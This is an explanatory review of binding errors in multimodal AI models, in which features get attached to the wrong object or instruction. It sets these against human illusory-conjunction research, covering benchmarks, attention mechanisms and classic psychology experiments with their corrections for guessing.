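# Binding errors in multimodal models, and what human illusory conjunctions predict about them

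## What a binding error is

A binding error occurs when a system registers every part of a scene or request but attaches a part to the wrong thing. For example, a model shown a red square and a blue circle may describe a blue square and a red circle. It reports the right colours and shapes but pairs them incorrectly. Similarly, a model asked to "shorten paragraph 1, translate paragraph 2" may translate paragraph 1 and shorten paragraph 2.

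People also make binding errors. When a task overloads their attention, or when objects are too close together, they sometimes report a red square after seeing a red circle and a green square. Psychologists call this an illusory conjunction and have studied it for more than forty years. Researchers who work on multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, have adopted the psychologists' vocabulary and often their explanation. It is less clear whether the human findings predict when a model will make binding errors.

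An entity is the thing a property or an instruction belongs to, such as an object, a person, a file, a paragraph or a speaker. A feature is a single property value, such as red, square or left. Binding means representing which features or instructions belong to which entity. Some papers call a failure of binding "misbinding".

The terms come from the study of vision, but there are good precedents for using them more widely. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, apply the word "object" to spoken words, categories, behaviours and goals as well as to apples and pears. The linguist Ray Jackendoff argued that language poses a larger binding problem than vision does. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* takes up his example, "The little star's beside a big star", and puts the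 number of bindings in it orders of magnitude above the number in a typical visual example. These precedents justify using the same terms for vision and language, but they don't show that the same mechanism fails in both.

### Four wrong outcomes

At least three things besides a binding error can cause a wrong answer to the same request about the same picture.

| Outcome | Picture of a red square and a blue circle | "Shorten paragraph 1, translate paragraph 2" |
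|---|---|---|
| Binding error | The model describes a blue square and a red circle | It translates paragraph 1 and shortens paragraph 2 |
| Feature error | It describes a green square and a blue circle | It turns paragraph 1 into verse and translates paragraph 2 |
| Omission | It describes the red square only | It shortens paragraph 1 and leaves paragraph 2 as it was |
| Non-existent entity | It adds a triangle | It adds a third paragraph |

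One output can contain several of these errors. If the model describes a red square and a red circle, it has attached red to the wrong entity and left out blue.

Ordinary accuracy scores count all four outcomes as the same failure. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to distinguish them and gives the most exact definition available of a binding error. Each question concerns a group of entities of one class, such as a row of cars in which car *i* has colour *aᵢ*, and asks for the colour of a target car *t*. A wrong answer is a binding error if it equals *aⱼ* for some other car *j* in the row, and an "out-of-set hallucination" if it matches no car in the row. If the row has a red, a white and a blue car and the question is about the red one, "white" is a binding error and "green" is an out-of-set hallucination.

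The rule has two weaknesses. First, it counts "green" as out-of-set even if a green awning hangs behind the cars. Second, it classifies answers by their content, regardless of what produced them. If a model could not make out the colour and guessed at random among ten, two of the nine wrong colours would belong to the other cars, so about two in nine of its wrong guesses would count as binding errors. A count of binding errors therefore means little without a comparison to the number that guessing would produce.

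The word "hallucination" blurs the categories further. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) defines attribute hallucination as identifying an object correctly but getting its properties wrong, which covers both feature errors and binding errors. Other work uses the word for reporting objects that are not there. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, tested whether this second kind of hallucination is correlated with errors about positions, colours, counts and roles. For each of 200 images, the paper compared a model's accuracy on questions about those properties with how often LLaVA-1.5, an open model, was wrong about whether an object was present. The correlation was about −0.05 (95% interval −0.19 to 0.09). The measure is noisy because each image came with only a few questions, but it is enough to rule out a moderate correlation,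 so a model that rarely invents objects may still be poor at saying which properties belong to which objects.

Generated images need a different measure, because a jacket in a new picture never matches the requested one exactly. *MultiBind* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that assign clothes, poses and expressions to several people in one scene, where the jacket meant for Subject A can turn up on Subject B. It measures how closely each generated person resembles each person in the real target photograph. It then subtracts the resemblance those people already had to one another, since two people in dark coats, for example, look alike in the photograph itself. If a generated person has only become less like their own original, the paper calls it drift, which is close to a feature error. If two people have each become more like the other's original, it is a swap.

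### Why the problem arises at all

Suppose a system has one unit for red, one for blue, one for square and one for circle, and stores a scene by switching on the unit for every feature it detects. Then

red + square + blue + circle = blue + square + red + circle

Addition ignores order, so the sum records which features are present but not which belong together. Two scenes that group the same features differently produce the same sum, so no later stage can recover the grouping from the sum alone. Greff and colleagues give the example of a red apple and a green pear, which such a system cannot tell from a green apple and a red pear. This is called the "superposition catastrophe".

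*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the information lost when a scene's features are recorded without their combinations. It describes each scene with two codes. The feature code records which features occur anywhere in the scene, and the object code records which combinations of features occur as objects. The feature code can be derived from the object code, but not the reverse. With two colours and two shapes, all present, seven different sets of objects fit the same feature code: two sets of two objects, four sets of three, and one set of all four. Even if a system knows there are exactly two objects, two scenes remain possible.

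The gap between knowing a scene's features and knowing its objects widens quickly. The paper's test images each hold 18 objects drawn from eight colours and eight shapes. Specifying which objects are present takes 39.9 bits, but specifying which features are present takes only 7.0. A system that identified every feature correctly would still lack about 33 of the 39.9 bits.

One way to remove the ambiguity is a conjunctive code, which has a separate unit for every combination, such as red square or blue square, so the two scenes activate different units. But this takes far more units than a compositional code, which reuses the same unit for red whichever entity is red and so needs only one unit per value. With five dimensions (say colour, shape, size, texture and position) and ten values each, a compositional code needs 5 × 10 = 50 units, while a conjunctive code needs 10⁵ = 100,000. A sixth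 dimension would raise these totals to 60 and one million.

A strictly conjunctive code also makes learning harder, because the system must learn each combination of features separately. In a compositional code, what it learns about red triangles carries over to other red things. Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue in *No Coincidence, George* that no system, biological or artificial, can escape a tradeoff, because the overlap between representations that lets knowledge carry over also makes items easier to confuse when several are in use at once. They call this greater risk of confusion the "curse of generalization".

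There are options between 50 units and 100,000. O'Reilly and Busby, in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, describe a code with six feature units (three colours, three shapes) and one extra unit that responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. The extra unit switches on for a red circle with a green square but not for a red square with a green circle, and it distinguishes every such pair of two-object scenes. A network they trained on spatial relations used 200 internal units to cover more than 62,400 input configurations, and it performed well on arrangements that were not in its training. They still did not think such codes would be enough on their own in the brain, and expected selective attention to contribute to binding.

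Current models seem to be closer to the compositional end. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the internal representations of different single coloured shapes were in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. A red square should half resemble a red circle under a compositional code, but under a conjunctive code it should resemble a red circle no more than it resembles a blue one. The observed pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional ideal and at 0.63 with the conjunctive one. Some agreement with both is unavoidable, since an object resembles itself under either code. Each image held only one object, so the comparison identifies the kind of code but doesn't show that the code causes errors.

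### How the two kinds of model work

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Its vision encoder divides the image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A connector converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the patches and words as one sequence of tokens and produces its answer one token at a time, each a word or part of a word.

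Vectors in the sequence exchange information through an operation called attention. The model computes a query for each position, and a key and a value for every position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets. Position *i* receives the weighted average Σⱼ *wᵢⱼvⱼ*, where the weights add up to one. Each layer runs many of these operations, known as attention heads, in parallel, and the layers run one after another. When the question is "What colour is the square?", the simplest way for the model to answer correctly is to put the weight on the patches that cover the square. If the circle's patches get too much weight, the model may answer "blue". The shared name is not evidence that this operation works like human attention.

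Chodavarapu points out that none of the common designs has a component built to bind features to objects, so general-purpose attention layers handle the binding. The necessary information can still be present. Huang and colleagues tested a vision encoder called DINOv2 with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a given piece of information from a model's internal state. The probes recovered 92.2% of the information about which objects were present from the full set of patch vectors, and 48.5% from the single vector that summarizes the whole image. A sum of features therefore describes the patch grid poorly, since each vector there has its own place, but is a better description of a single vector that has to represent a whole scene. Huang and colleagues caution that a probe can find information that the model itself never uses.

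In a text-to-image model, a text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors. In the common diffusion design, an image generator then starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, attention lets every region of the image draw on the prompt's vectors, with queries coming from the image and keys and values from the text. For "a pink sunflower and a yellow flamingo", an example from Tian and colleagues, "pink" should affect the region where the sunflower is forming but not the flamingo's region. Binding can fail in the encoder, if the vector for "flamingo" contains some information from "pink", or in the generator, if the flamingo's region draws on the wrong word. The model could also produce a pink flamingo because most flamingos in photographs are pink. Some systems also accept reference photographs, which gives them more entities to keep apart.

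### What it would take for human evidence to predict machine errors

If a person and a model both report a blue square that was never there, the match proves little about whether their errors have the same cause. Any system that reuses units for features can recombine those features wrongly, and the wrong answers will look alike whatever caused them. Human evidence predicts machine behaviour only if the same conditions make errors more or less common in both. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, ran tests of this sort on models that newer ones have since replaced. They varied both the number of objects in a scene and how many features the objects shared, because human performance depends on both.

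A rise in errors with load, the amount a person or model must handle at once, is weak evidence of a binding failure on its own. More items can make a task harder even when it requires no binding. Chodavarapu drew scenes of one to five coloured shapes and asked LLaVA-1.5 only whether a given colour was present, and the error rate still climbed from 6% with one shape to 42% with five. A prediction about binding therefore succeeds only if binding errors increase by more than a general loss of accuracy would explain.

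In the human experiments, load can mean the number of items, a competing task, or the demands on memory. The number of items carries over easily to a picture or a prompt, but brief exposure doesn't. A person who has seen a display for a fraction of a second can't look again, whereas a model's patch vectors and instructions normally stay available until the answer is finished. Reaction times are also hard to compare, and Campbell and colleagues measured accuracy instead. Where a condition does have a counterpart in models, the prediction can fail. If spacing objects further apart helps people but doesn't change a model's binding errors, the two probably go wrong for different reasons, even when their wrong answers are identical.

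## The case that attention binds features in human vision

The most influential explanation of illusory conjunctions is that people need attention to combine features. The psychologist Anne Treisman and her colleagues proposed this in 1977 as feature integration theory, and *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) gave the classic statement of it. In their account, vision works in two stages. In the first, separate systems analyse the whole scene at once, each along one dimension, such as colour, orientation or direction of movement. This stage registers that red, green, vertical and horizontal are present, but doesn't tie any colour to any orientation. In the second stage, attention, which they call the "glue", moves from one location to the next and combines the features at each into a single object.

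The theory therefore implies that people use a compositional code, which leaves it ambiguous which colour goes with which shape. Attention can resolve this ambiguity by taking in one location at a time, so that only one object's features are available to combine.

The theory also has to explain why people don't see colourless shapes outside the focus of attention. Treisman and Gelade suggest that unattended features also combine before they reach awareness, but with nothing reliable to guide them. Expectations help, so even a distracted person is unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. Without such expectations, features may combine at random, and some of the combinations will be illusory conjunctions. Coloured letters and shapes are therefore good stimuli for the experiments, because people don't expect a T to be any particular colour.

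The theory also predicts that someone could notice red in a scene without knowing where it is. But to identify a red square correctly, they must first locate it, because attention joins features by place.

### Searching for a feature and for a combination

Treisman and Gelade first tested the theory by timing searches. Six people looked at cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters and pressed one key if the card contained a target and another if it didn't. The other letters were always brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition the target was a green T, which has the colour of the Xs and the shape of the Ts, so neither feature alone identifies it. In the other condition the target was any blue letter or any S, so a single feature was enough.

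| Target | Extra time per letter, target present | Extra time per letter, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Green T (a combination) | 28.7 ms | 67.1 ms |
| Blue letter or S (a single feature) | 3.1 ms | 25.1 ms |

According to the fitted lines, finding a green T among 30 letters took about 1.26 seconds, and finding a blue letter or an S took about 0.54. People who check letters one by one and stop at the target will check about half of them on average when the target is there and all of them when it isn't, so each extra letter should add half as much time when the target is there. In the search for the green T, the observed ratio was 0.43.

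With only one letter on the card, the difference between the conditions disappeared. People confirmed a green T in 422 milliseconds, compared with 426 for an S and 446 for a blue letter. This fits the theory well, because the features of a single object can't belong to anything else.

Two further experiments count against the idea that the search for a green T shows the one-by-one pattern only because it is harder than the search for a blue letter. In the first, Treisman and Gelade varied how distinct the colours and shapes were. The extra time per letter ranged from 20.5 milliseconds for an easy combination to 55.1 for a difficult one, but in both cases search time rose in a straight line and the ratio stayed near one half. In the second, people looked for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones, a search that depends on size alone. This search was slower on average than the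 search for a green T and sometimes took three seconds, but its times did not rise in a straight line.

Practice didn't remove the pattern either. Two volunteers continued for 13 blocks (1,664 trials), and their search times for the green T still rose linearly with the number of items displayed. If they had developed a dedicated detector for green Ts, a small piece of conjunctive code, the line should have flattened. The evidence is limited to two people and one letter, and Treisman and Gelade allowed that longer or different training might produce such a detector.

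Search times are only indirect evidence about binding errors, because people in these experiments had as long as they needed and reported a green T that wasn't there on only 0.8% of trials. The theory implies that they would make more of these mistakes if they couldn't attend to each letter in turn.

### Reporting digits first and coloured shapes second

Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, tried to induce binding errors. They reasoned that a brief exposure, too many items or a competing task would each prevent people from focusing attention on each object in turn.

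Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, describe one of the experiments. Four coloured shapes appeared briefly in two rows, with a black digit on either side. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, large or small, filled or hollow, and no two had the same colour. A marker then appeared where one of the four had been. Participants named the digits first, then described the shape at the marker. They had been instructed to prioritise the digits and to spread their attention across the space between them. The digit task served as a competing load, meant to keep participants from focusing their attention on any single shape.

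Treisman and Schmidt compared binding errors, which they called conjunction errors, with feature errors. Feature errors show how often people misperceive or guess, so an excess of conjunction errors indicates that features have switched between objects. They found this excess in several experiments with the digit task, but not when they removed the task.

That last comparison is central to the case for attention, but the conditions differed in more than the digit task. Participants without the digit task also knew in advance where the target would appear. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, objected that exposure time and the delay before the answer differed too.

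Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, gives the error rates for another experiment in the series. Participants saw three coloured letters between two digits, named the digits, and then said whether a target, such as a red N, had been among the letters. Some displays had no red N but contained both of its parts, for example a green N, a red X and a blue S. Others had an N but no red, for example a green N, a brown X and a blue S. Participants reported the missing target on 35% of trials when both parts were present and on 22% when one part was absent. When the target was present, they reported it on 68% of trials.

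The 22% is a baseline for misperception and guessing. Subtracting it from the raw 35% leaves 13 percentage points for wrong combinations, which is still a substantial effect.

Participants could also produce those 13 points without seeing an illusory letter, by noticing some red and an N and answering yes. To check for this, Treisman and Schmidt showed participants five coloured letters and asked whether any two matched in both colour and shape. The displays differed in how many ways swapped features could create a false match. According to Prinzmetal, this number predicted the false matches independently of how many features the letters shared overall, which a simple tally of features would not explain.

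Later experiments continue to find these errors. In *The eye that binds*, a study of whether eye movements disrupt binding, most participants made more conjunction errors than other errors, though individuals differed widely.

### The correction for guessing

Comparing conjunction errors with feature errors takes some arithmetic, because a person who guesses will sometimes name the other object's colour by chance. In a hypothetical experiment, a screen shows two letters of different colours, drawn from four possible colours, and a participant reports the colour of one letter on each of 100 trials.

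| Report | Trials |
|---|---|
| The letter's own colour | 80 |
| The other letter's colour | 12 |
| One of the two absent colours | 8 |

Someone who saw no colour and guessed evenly among the four would name an absent colour half the time, the correct colour a quarter of the time and the other letter's colour a quarter of the time. The 8 reports of absent colours therefore suggest about 16 guesses, including about 4 that named the correct colour and about 4 that named the other letter's colour. Subtracting those last 4 from the 12 reports of the other letter's colour leaves about 8 illusory conjunctions.

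For this design the estimate is *C* − *F*/2, where *C* is the number of conjunction errors and *F* the number of feature errors. More generally, with *k* possible colours and *m* different ones on screen, guesses spread evenly, so each absent colour attracts *F*/(*k* − *m*) of them. The *m* − 1 wrong colours on screen attract the same number each, and the estimate becomes

*C* − *F*(*m* − 1)/(*k* − *m*)

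The estimate depends heavily on the number of possible colours. With the same 12 and 8 reports and two colours on screen, the formula gives 4 illusory conjunctions if there are three possible colours, 8 if there are four, and between 10 and 11 if there are eight. Counts from experiments with different sets of colours are comparable only after this correction.

The formula assumes that guesses fall evenly on all the colours, which commonly fails in two ways. A participant who knows that the two letters always differ in colour, and who has seen the other letter's colour, will avoid guessing it. The formula then subtracts too much. Henderson and McClelland suspected this in one of their experiments, where conjunction errors were rarer than guessing predicted. A participant may also see both colours clearly, have no idea which belongs to which letter, and pick one. Half of these choices will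 be wrong, and since none involves an absent colour, the formula subtracts nothing. These errors are genuine failures of binding, but the participant may not have experienced a letter in the wrong colour.

Newer studies replace the subtraction with a statistical model. In *Neural Correlates of Visual Feature Binding*, Ro, Pierce and colleagues flashed a coloured triangle and a coloured diamond for 150 milliseconds between two small Ts. Their 18 participants first said whether the Ts pointed the same way, then gave the triangle's colour and orientation. They were right on 35% of trials, gave the correct orientation with the diamond's colour on 23%, and made some other error on 42%. The model separately estimates how often people perceived each feature and how often they paired the triangle's features correctly. The estimate for correct pairing was 0.58, where 1 is perfect binding and 0.5 is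 chance. The task was deliberately hard, so this estimate shows how badly binding can fail in healthy adults but doesn't indicate how often it fails in daily life.

### Inside and outside the focus of attention

If attention joins whatever it covers, the area it covers should determine which features can swap. Cohen and Ivry (1989), in *Illusory Conjunctions Inside and Outside the Focus of Attention*, tested this with two coloured letters and a competing digit task. Outside the focus of attention, the letters swapped features only when they were less than one degree of visual angle apart, about the width of a little finger at arm's length. When they were more than two degrees apart, conjunction errors were rarer than chance would predict.

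In two further experiments, participants knew in advance where two digits would appear and had to report them first, which encouraged them to spread their attention from one digit to the other. When both letters fell between the digits, illusory conjunctions could occur however far apart the letters were. The region where this happened narrowed when the digits were closer together and widened when they were further apart, as if attention were a spotlight with an adjustable beam.

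The raw figures from one of these experiments show why the correction for guessing is needed. According to Henderson and McClelland, participants gave the other letter's colour on 11.6% of trials and an absent colour, which is a feature error, on 16.3%. There were two absent colours and only one wrong colour on screen, so guessing would produce the other letter's colour half as often as an absent one, which accounts for about 8.2 of the 11.6 points. The remaining 3.4 or so are an average over all letter positions, including those where Cohen and Ivry found little or no effect.

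These results complicate the idea of attention as glue. A wide focus that takes in two objects allows their features to mix even across a large gap, so what protects binding is attention to one object at a time, and attention to the scene as a whole does not. The results also suggest that features outside the focus are not entirely adrift. Cohen and Ivry proposed that such features may carry a rough location, which would explain why only close neighbours exchanged them. (Henderson and McClelland later disputed part of the spotlight account, having found that the position of the second letter made little difference.)

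### Similar colours and similar letters

According to the original theory, unattended features could combine freely. Ivry and Prinzmetal (1991), in *Effect of feature similarity on illusory conjunctions*, tested whether similar features change places more readily than dissimilar ones. Their first experiment used red, orange, green and blue letters. Participants compared two digits and then reported the colour and identity of a target letter that had a second coloured letter beside it. After correction for guessing, illusory conjunctions occurred on 14.6% of trials when the two colours were similar, such as green and blue, and on 8.1% when they were dissimilar, such as green and red. In a second experiment, which tested shapes and used W and M or T and L as the similar pairs, the rates were 10.0% for similar letters and 3.9% for dissimilar ones.

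Some apparent illusory conjunctions could be simple misperceptions of a single feature. People are more likely to mistake green for blue than for red even when no blue is present, and this mistake would look like an illusory conjunction whenever the neighbouring letter happened to be blue. Ivry and Prinzmetal therefore repeated the experiments with features that were easy to see. They removed the digit task and showed strings of five letters, so that each relevant colour or shape appeared more than once.

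| What was similar or dissimilar | Reports of an absent value | Illusory conjunctions, similar | Illusory conjunctions, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Under 1% | 25.6% | 22.1% |
| Letters | About 2% | 18.8% | 8.3% |

Similarity still had an effect when people almost never reported a colour or letter that wasn't there. The effect for colours had shrunk to 3.5 points, but the effect for letters remained large. Guessing between two clearly seen colours would not produce this pattern either, because such guesses would not favour similar colours.

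Ivry and Prinzmetal offered several explanations without choosing among them. Similar items may form a perceptual group, and features may change places more easily within a group. Alternatively, the traces of the features may fade after the person has identified them, and similar traces may become hard to tell apart sooner.

Treisman and Schmidt tested whether two objects of the same shape and size were more likely to exchange colours, and found no effect. The positive result concerns similarity in the feature that is exchanged. On this evidence, an observer is more likely to swap two people's coats in memory or perception if the coats are navy and black than if they are navy and yellow, but it doesn't follow that a swap is more likely if the two people are the same height.

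In the last two experiments, illusory conjunctions occurred without a competing task, and those involving colour were more frequent than in the first experiment. The letters were almost touching and away from the centre of gaze, where crowding could have interfered with their perception.

### A patient with damage to both parietal lobes

In all these experiments the display vanished after a fraction of a second, but a patient known as R.M. made binding errors while the objects were still in front of him. Two strokes had damaged both his parietal lobes, which help to direct attention and represent space. *Parietal Contributions to Visual Feature Binding* (Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman, 1995) first described his case. When he saw two letters in different colours, he often reported one letter in the colour of the other. *The Interaction of Spatial and Object Pathways* (Robertson and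 colleagues, 1997) later reported that he did so even when he looked directly at one of the letters and had up to ten seconds to respond.

R.M. could still perceive features. Reynolds and Desimone (1999), in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*, note that he did much better on less demanding tasks, such as detecting an item that stands out from the rest, and that the strokes had spared his temporal lobes, which are important for recognising objects. However, *A world unglued*, a review of similar patients, describes him as greatly impaired at reporting an item's position, whether on the screen or relative to another item. This fits the theory. If attention binds features by selecting a location, a person who can't use locations should see the right colours and letters but pair them badly.

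R.M.'s case is relevant to vision-language models because they also keep their input available while they answer. His errors show that continued access to a scene is not enough for correct binding, at least in a damaged brain. But he is one patient, his extensive injuries reached beyond the parietal lobes, and his errors could reflect a loss of either attention or spatial information.

A second case is a cleaner test of attention. Cohen and Rafal (1991), in *Attention and Feature Integration*, studied a patient who made more illusory conjunctions on the side of space opposite the brain lesion. When the researchers removed a competing digit task, errors on that side fell sharply. The lesion was the same in both conditions, so the competing task must have contributed to the errors.

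### How attention could do the joining

Recordings from monkeys suggest a mechanism. Each visual neuron responds to a limited region of the visual field, called its receptive field, and these regions are larger at later stages of processing. In the inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects, a receptive field can include the whole centre of the visual field, so two objects often fall within the same receptive field.

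Reynolds and Desimone illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary neurons, one that responds to vertical bars of any colour and one that responds to dark bars of any orientation. If a vertical bar and a dark bar appear together, both neurons are partly active, but their activity, like a sum of features, does not show which feature belongs to which bar.

In the recordings, a neuron's response to two objects was close to a weighted average of its responses to each alone. When the monkey attended to one object, the neuron responded almost as if the other were absent. With one object filtered out, the activity of both neurons reflects the remaining bar, so its features can't be confused with the other's. On this account, attention binds features by briefly filtering out the competing object, without labelling which colour belongs to which shape. The recordings show this filtering, but not that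 its failure causes the illusory conjunctions people report.

### Swap errors in memory

Treisman and Gelade expected that features correctly joined by attention could separate again in memory, through decay or interference. Researchers have since measured errors of this sort in working memory, the short-term store for information in current use. In these errors, called swap errors, a person asked about one remembered item instead recalls a feature of another.

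Fallon, Mattiesing and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring versus updating in working memory reveal differential roles of attention*, showed people two coloured arrows for two seconds. After a delay, an arrow in one of the two colours appeared, and participants turned it to the direction they remembered for that colour. If the magenta arrow had pointed to 45° and the green one to 200°, turning the magenta arrow to about 200° would probably be a swap. A response of 50° would suggest an imprecise memory of the correct arrow, and 300° would suggest a guess. A single response can't show for certain which of these occurred, so they fitted a model that estimates the share of each kind over many trials.

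Some participants' trials included a second pair of arrows during the delay. In one condition people had to ignore the new pair and remember the old one, and in another they had to forget the old pair and remember the new one. Both conditions involved four arrows, two of which were relevant at the end. Ignoring the new pair increased swap errors, even compared with an equally long delay without distractors, but replacing the old pair did not. The number of arrows people had seen therefore cannot explain the difference, which came from the memory load of protecting two arrows while two others came into view.

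Swap errors also generally become more common as people have to remember more items. Part of this increase is due to chance. Suppose, for example, that a response counts as a swap if it falls within 15° of a remembered arrow other than the target. Each such arrow covers 30 of the 360 degrees. With two arrows in memory, a random response lands near the one wrong arrow about 8% of the time. With six arrows, it lands near one of the five wrong arrows about 42% of the time if their ranges don't overlap, so a person who only guessed would appear to make five times as many swaps.

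A model that estimates random guesses separately removes this part of the increase. The remaining increase is better evidence that remembered items interfere with one another, and it can occur without a brief display or a competing task. In Fallon and colleagues' experiment, people had two seconds to look at two arrows, ample time to attend to each. The errors arose afterwards or during recall.

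## Doubts about illusory conjunctions, and what survives them

If people can forget which features belonged together, some of the errors that Treisman and Schmidt attributed to perception may have arisen in memory. Their participants named two digits before describing a coloured shape, which gave them time to forget its colour. Other critics have blamed misidentified letters, the limits of peripheral vision, or overly complicated tasks. These objections matter for models because each changes when we should expect binding errors.

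### Errors with and without a competing task

Navon and Ehrlich's *Illusory conjunctions* tests the effect of the digit task without the accompanying differences in exposure time, delay and knowledge of the target's location. Participants searched for a probe among three items, and in one condition they also compared two digits at the sides. A conjunction error meant accepting a probe that mixed features from two of the items, and a feature error meant accepting a probe with a feature that none of them had. Conjunction errors were more common than feature errors, but equally so with and without the digit task.

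Navon and Ehrlich argued that the excess of conjunction errors over feature errors is not evidence about binding, because someone with only a vague impression of a display will more readily accept a probe whose features were both on the screen than one with a feature that wasn't. They also found that performance depended more on what happened after perception than on perception itself.

Henderson and McClelland took the point about memory seriously but noted that several of these results conflict with other studies. They suspected the matching task, in which people accept or reject a probe instead of naming what they saw, might be partly responsible.

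### Near and distant errors

Henderson and McClelland argue that researchers have treated two different errors as one. The more common kind occurs between close neighbours and resembles crowding, in which a person cannot identify an object in peripheral vision because other objects are too close to it. A person looking straight ahead can identify a single letter off to one side but may fail when other letters flank it. Neighbours interfere if their distance from the letter is less than roughly half the letter's distance from the centre of gaze, so neighbours up to about two degrees away interfere with a letter four degrees from the centre.

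Near errors don't require a brief display or a competing task. In a 1995 experiment that Henderson and McClelland describe, Prinzmetal and two colleagues placed a tight string of four letters away from the centre of the screen. Participants often gave the target letter its neighbour's colour, whether the string stayed up for 150 milliseconds or 15 seconds, and whether or not they had a second task. In earlier work, Henderson found that near errors, like crowding, disappear beyond a certain spacing and depend on the number of neighbours.

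*Demystifying visual awareness* (Rosenholtz, 2020) offers a mechanism in which peripheral vision summarises each region of the scene with a large set of statistics, perhaps a thousand, and the regions grow with distance from the centre of gaze. A summary may preserve that a region contains white, black, horizontal and vertical bars, but not which bars are white. When observers attended to a crowded patch of white horizontal and black vertical bars, they still reported white vertical ones. How well people could judge such patches also predicted how hard the corresponding searches were. Searching for a green T may therefore be slow more because of crowding than because each letter needs attention.

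Binding errors between distant objects are better evidence about attention, because crowding can't explain them. In these errors, the two objects are at least as far apart as the target is from the centre of gaze, and sometimes on opposite sides of it. But far fewer studies have found them, and those studies typically used a brief display, a competing task and a pattern that covered the display afterwards.

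### Five experiments on distant errors

Henderson and McClelland's first experiment closely followed one by Cohen and Ivry. Participants saw two digits, one on each side of the centre, which they had to report first. Two letters in different colours, also on opposite sides, appeared with the digits for about an eighth of a second. One letter was the target, an X or an F, and the other was the distractor, always an O. The later experiments varied this procedure.

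| Experiment | Main change | Illusory conjunctions, after correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 5.1% |
| 2 | Participants ignored the digits | −0.9% |
| 3 | Participants always reported the target before the digits | 1.4% |
| 4 | More trials, and four possible target letters | 5.2% |
| 5 | A cue after the display set the order: digits first | 8.6% |
| 5 | The same, but target first | 5.4% |

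A negative figure means participants gave the distractor's colour less often than they would have by guessing. The estimates for the second and third experiments did not differ reliably from zero.

The second experiment answers one of Navon and Ehrlich's objections. The digits stayed on the screen and nobody knew where the target would appear, yet the errors vanished when participants could ignore the digits. The objection about exposure remains, because Henderson and McClelland had to cut the average exposure from 129 milliseconds to 62 and make the letters fainter to keep accuracy near 80%. Shorter exposure could have increased guessing and hidden a real effect, although conjunction errors, if anything, fell.

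In the third experiment, reporting the target letter first removed the effect, which could mean that the errors arise in memory. It could also mean that participants gave the letter priority while looking at the display because they always reported it first, and their accuracy on the digits did drop. The fifth experiment separated the order of report from priority during viewing. Participants learned which report came first only after the display had gone, and the digits came first on 80% of trials, so they had reason to keep prioritising the digits. Illusory conjunctions still occurred when the target came first, but at a lower rate. Memory therefore can't account for all of the errors, though naming the digits first may add to them. The comparison is imperfect because participants took longer overall on the rarer target-first trials and may have forgotten something in the meantime.

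The most surprising result was that only the target's position mattered, whereas Cohen and Ivry's spotlight account implies that both letters must be inside the beam of attention. In the fourth experiment, moving the target from just outside a digit to just inside it, on the side nearer the centre of gaze, raised the estimate by 3.5 percentage points. Moving the distractor in the same way changed it by 0.4 points. Henderson and McClelland propose that attending to a digit casts a "shadow" towards the centre of gaze. They suggest that a letter in the shadow is harder to perceive as a whole, so a colour from anywhere in the display can intrude. Thus only the conditions around the object that receives the wrong colour predict the error.

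These effects are fragile. Several of Henderson and McClelland's early attempts produced no illusory conjunctions, and they obtained them reliably only after closely copying Cohen and Ivry's procedure. They did not preregister the experiments or correct for the many comparisons of position they ran. However, the effect of target position recurred in the first, fourth and fifth experiments.

Their conclusion is a weaker version of Treisman's theory. People can normally perceive a few objects at once, with the right features, if the objects are not too close together and attention is not committed elsewhere. Binding fails in the way Treisman described only under strain, such as a demanding second task or too many items. Even errors like those of the patient R.M. are not decisive, because Henderson and McClelland had earlier built a computer model that processes a few objects in parallel and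 can accommodate the effects of such brain damage.

### Mistaking the distractor for the target

Donk (1999), in *Illusory conjunctions are an illusion*, proposed that these errors could occur without any failure of binding. If a display contains a red T and a green O, a participant who reports a green T may have mistaken the O for a T and reported its colour correctly. Donk found no sign of binding failures in four experiments meant to distinguish them from this confusion. Two more experiments suggested that the confusion was the likely source of the errors in standard experiments.

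Prinzmetal and colleagues replied in *Illusory conjunctions are alive and well* (2001) that confusion can produce some of these reports but doesn't explain many published findings. For example, the effect of similar colours seems hard for Donk to explain, because an O should not look more like a T when the two letters are closer in colour. However, confusion would produce the effect of similar letters.

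Henderson and McClelland's figures provide another test of Donk's explanation. A participant who mistook the O for the target would report the O's colour but have to guess which of the four possible target letters was present, so the reported letter should be wrong about three times as often as it is right. In the fourth experiment, participants reported the O's colour with the right letter on 6.1% of trials and with a wrong letter on 0.9%. On most of these trials, they must have perceived the target's shape and still given it the O's colour. This counts against Donk's explanation when the letters are far apart, but confusion could still be common between close neighbours.

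### Tasks that are too complex

Crowding doesn't explain every error in Treisman and Schmidt's experiments, because some involved letters at the centre of gaze. Rosenholtz attributes these to a general limit on how complex a decision people can make. Judging whether a cube is upright means choosing between two answers, as does judging whether a set of letters all match. Doing both at once means choosing among four combinations of answers. Identifying digits and several coloured letters from one brief display involves far more possible answers, and on this account people make mistakes because the whole task exceeds the limit.

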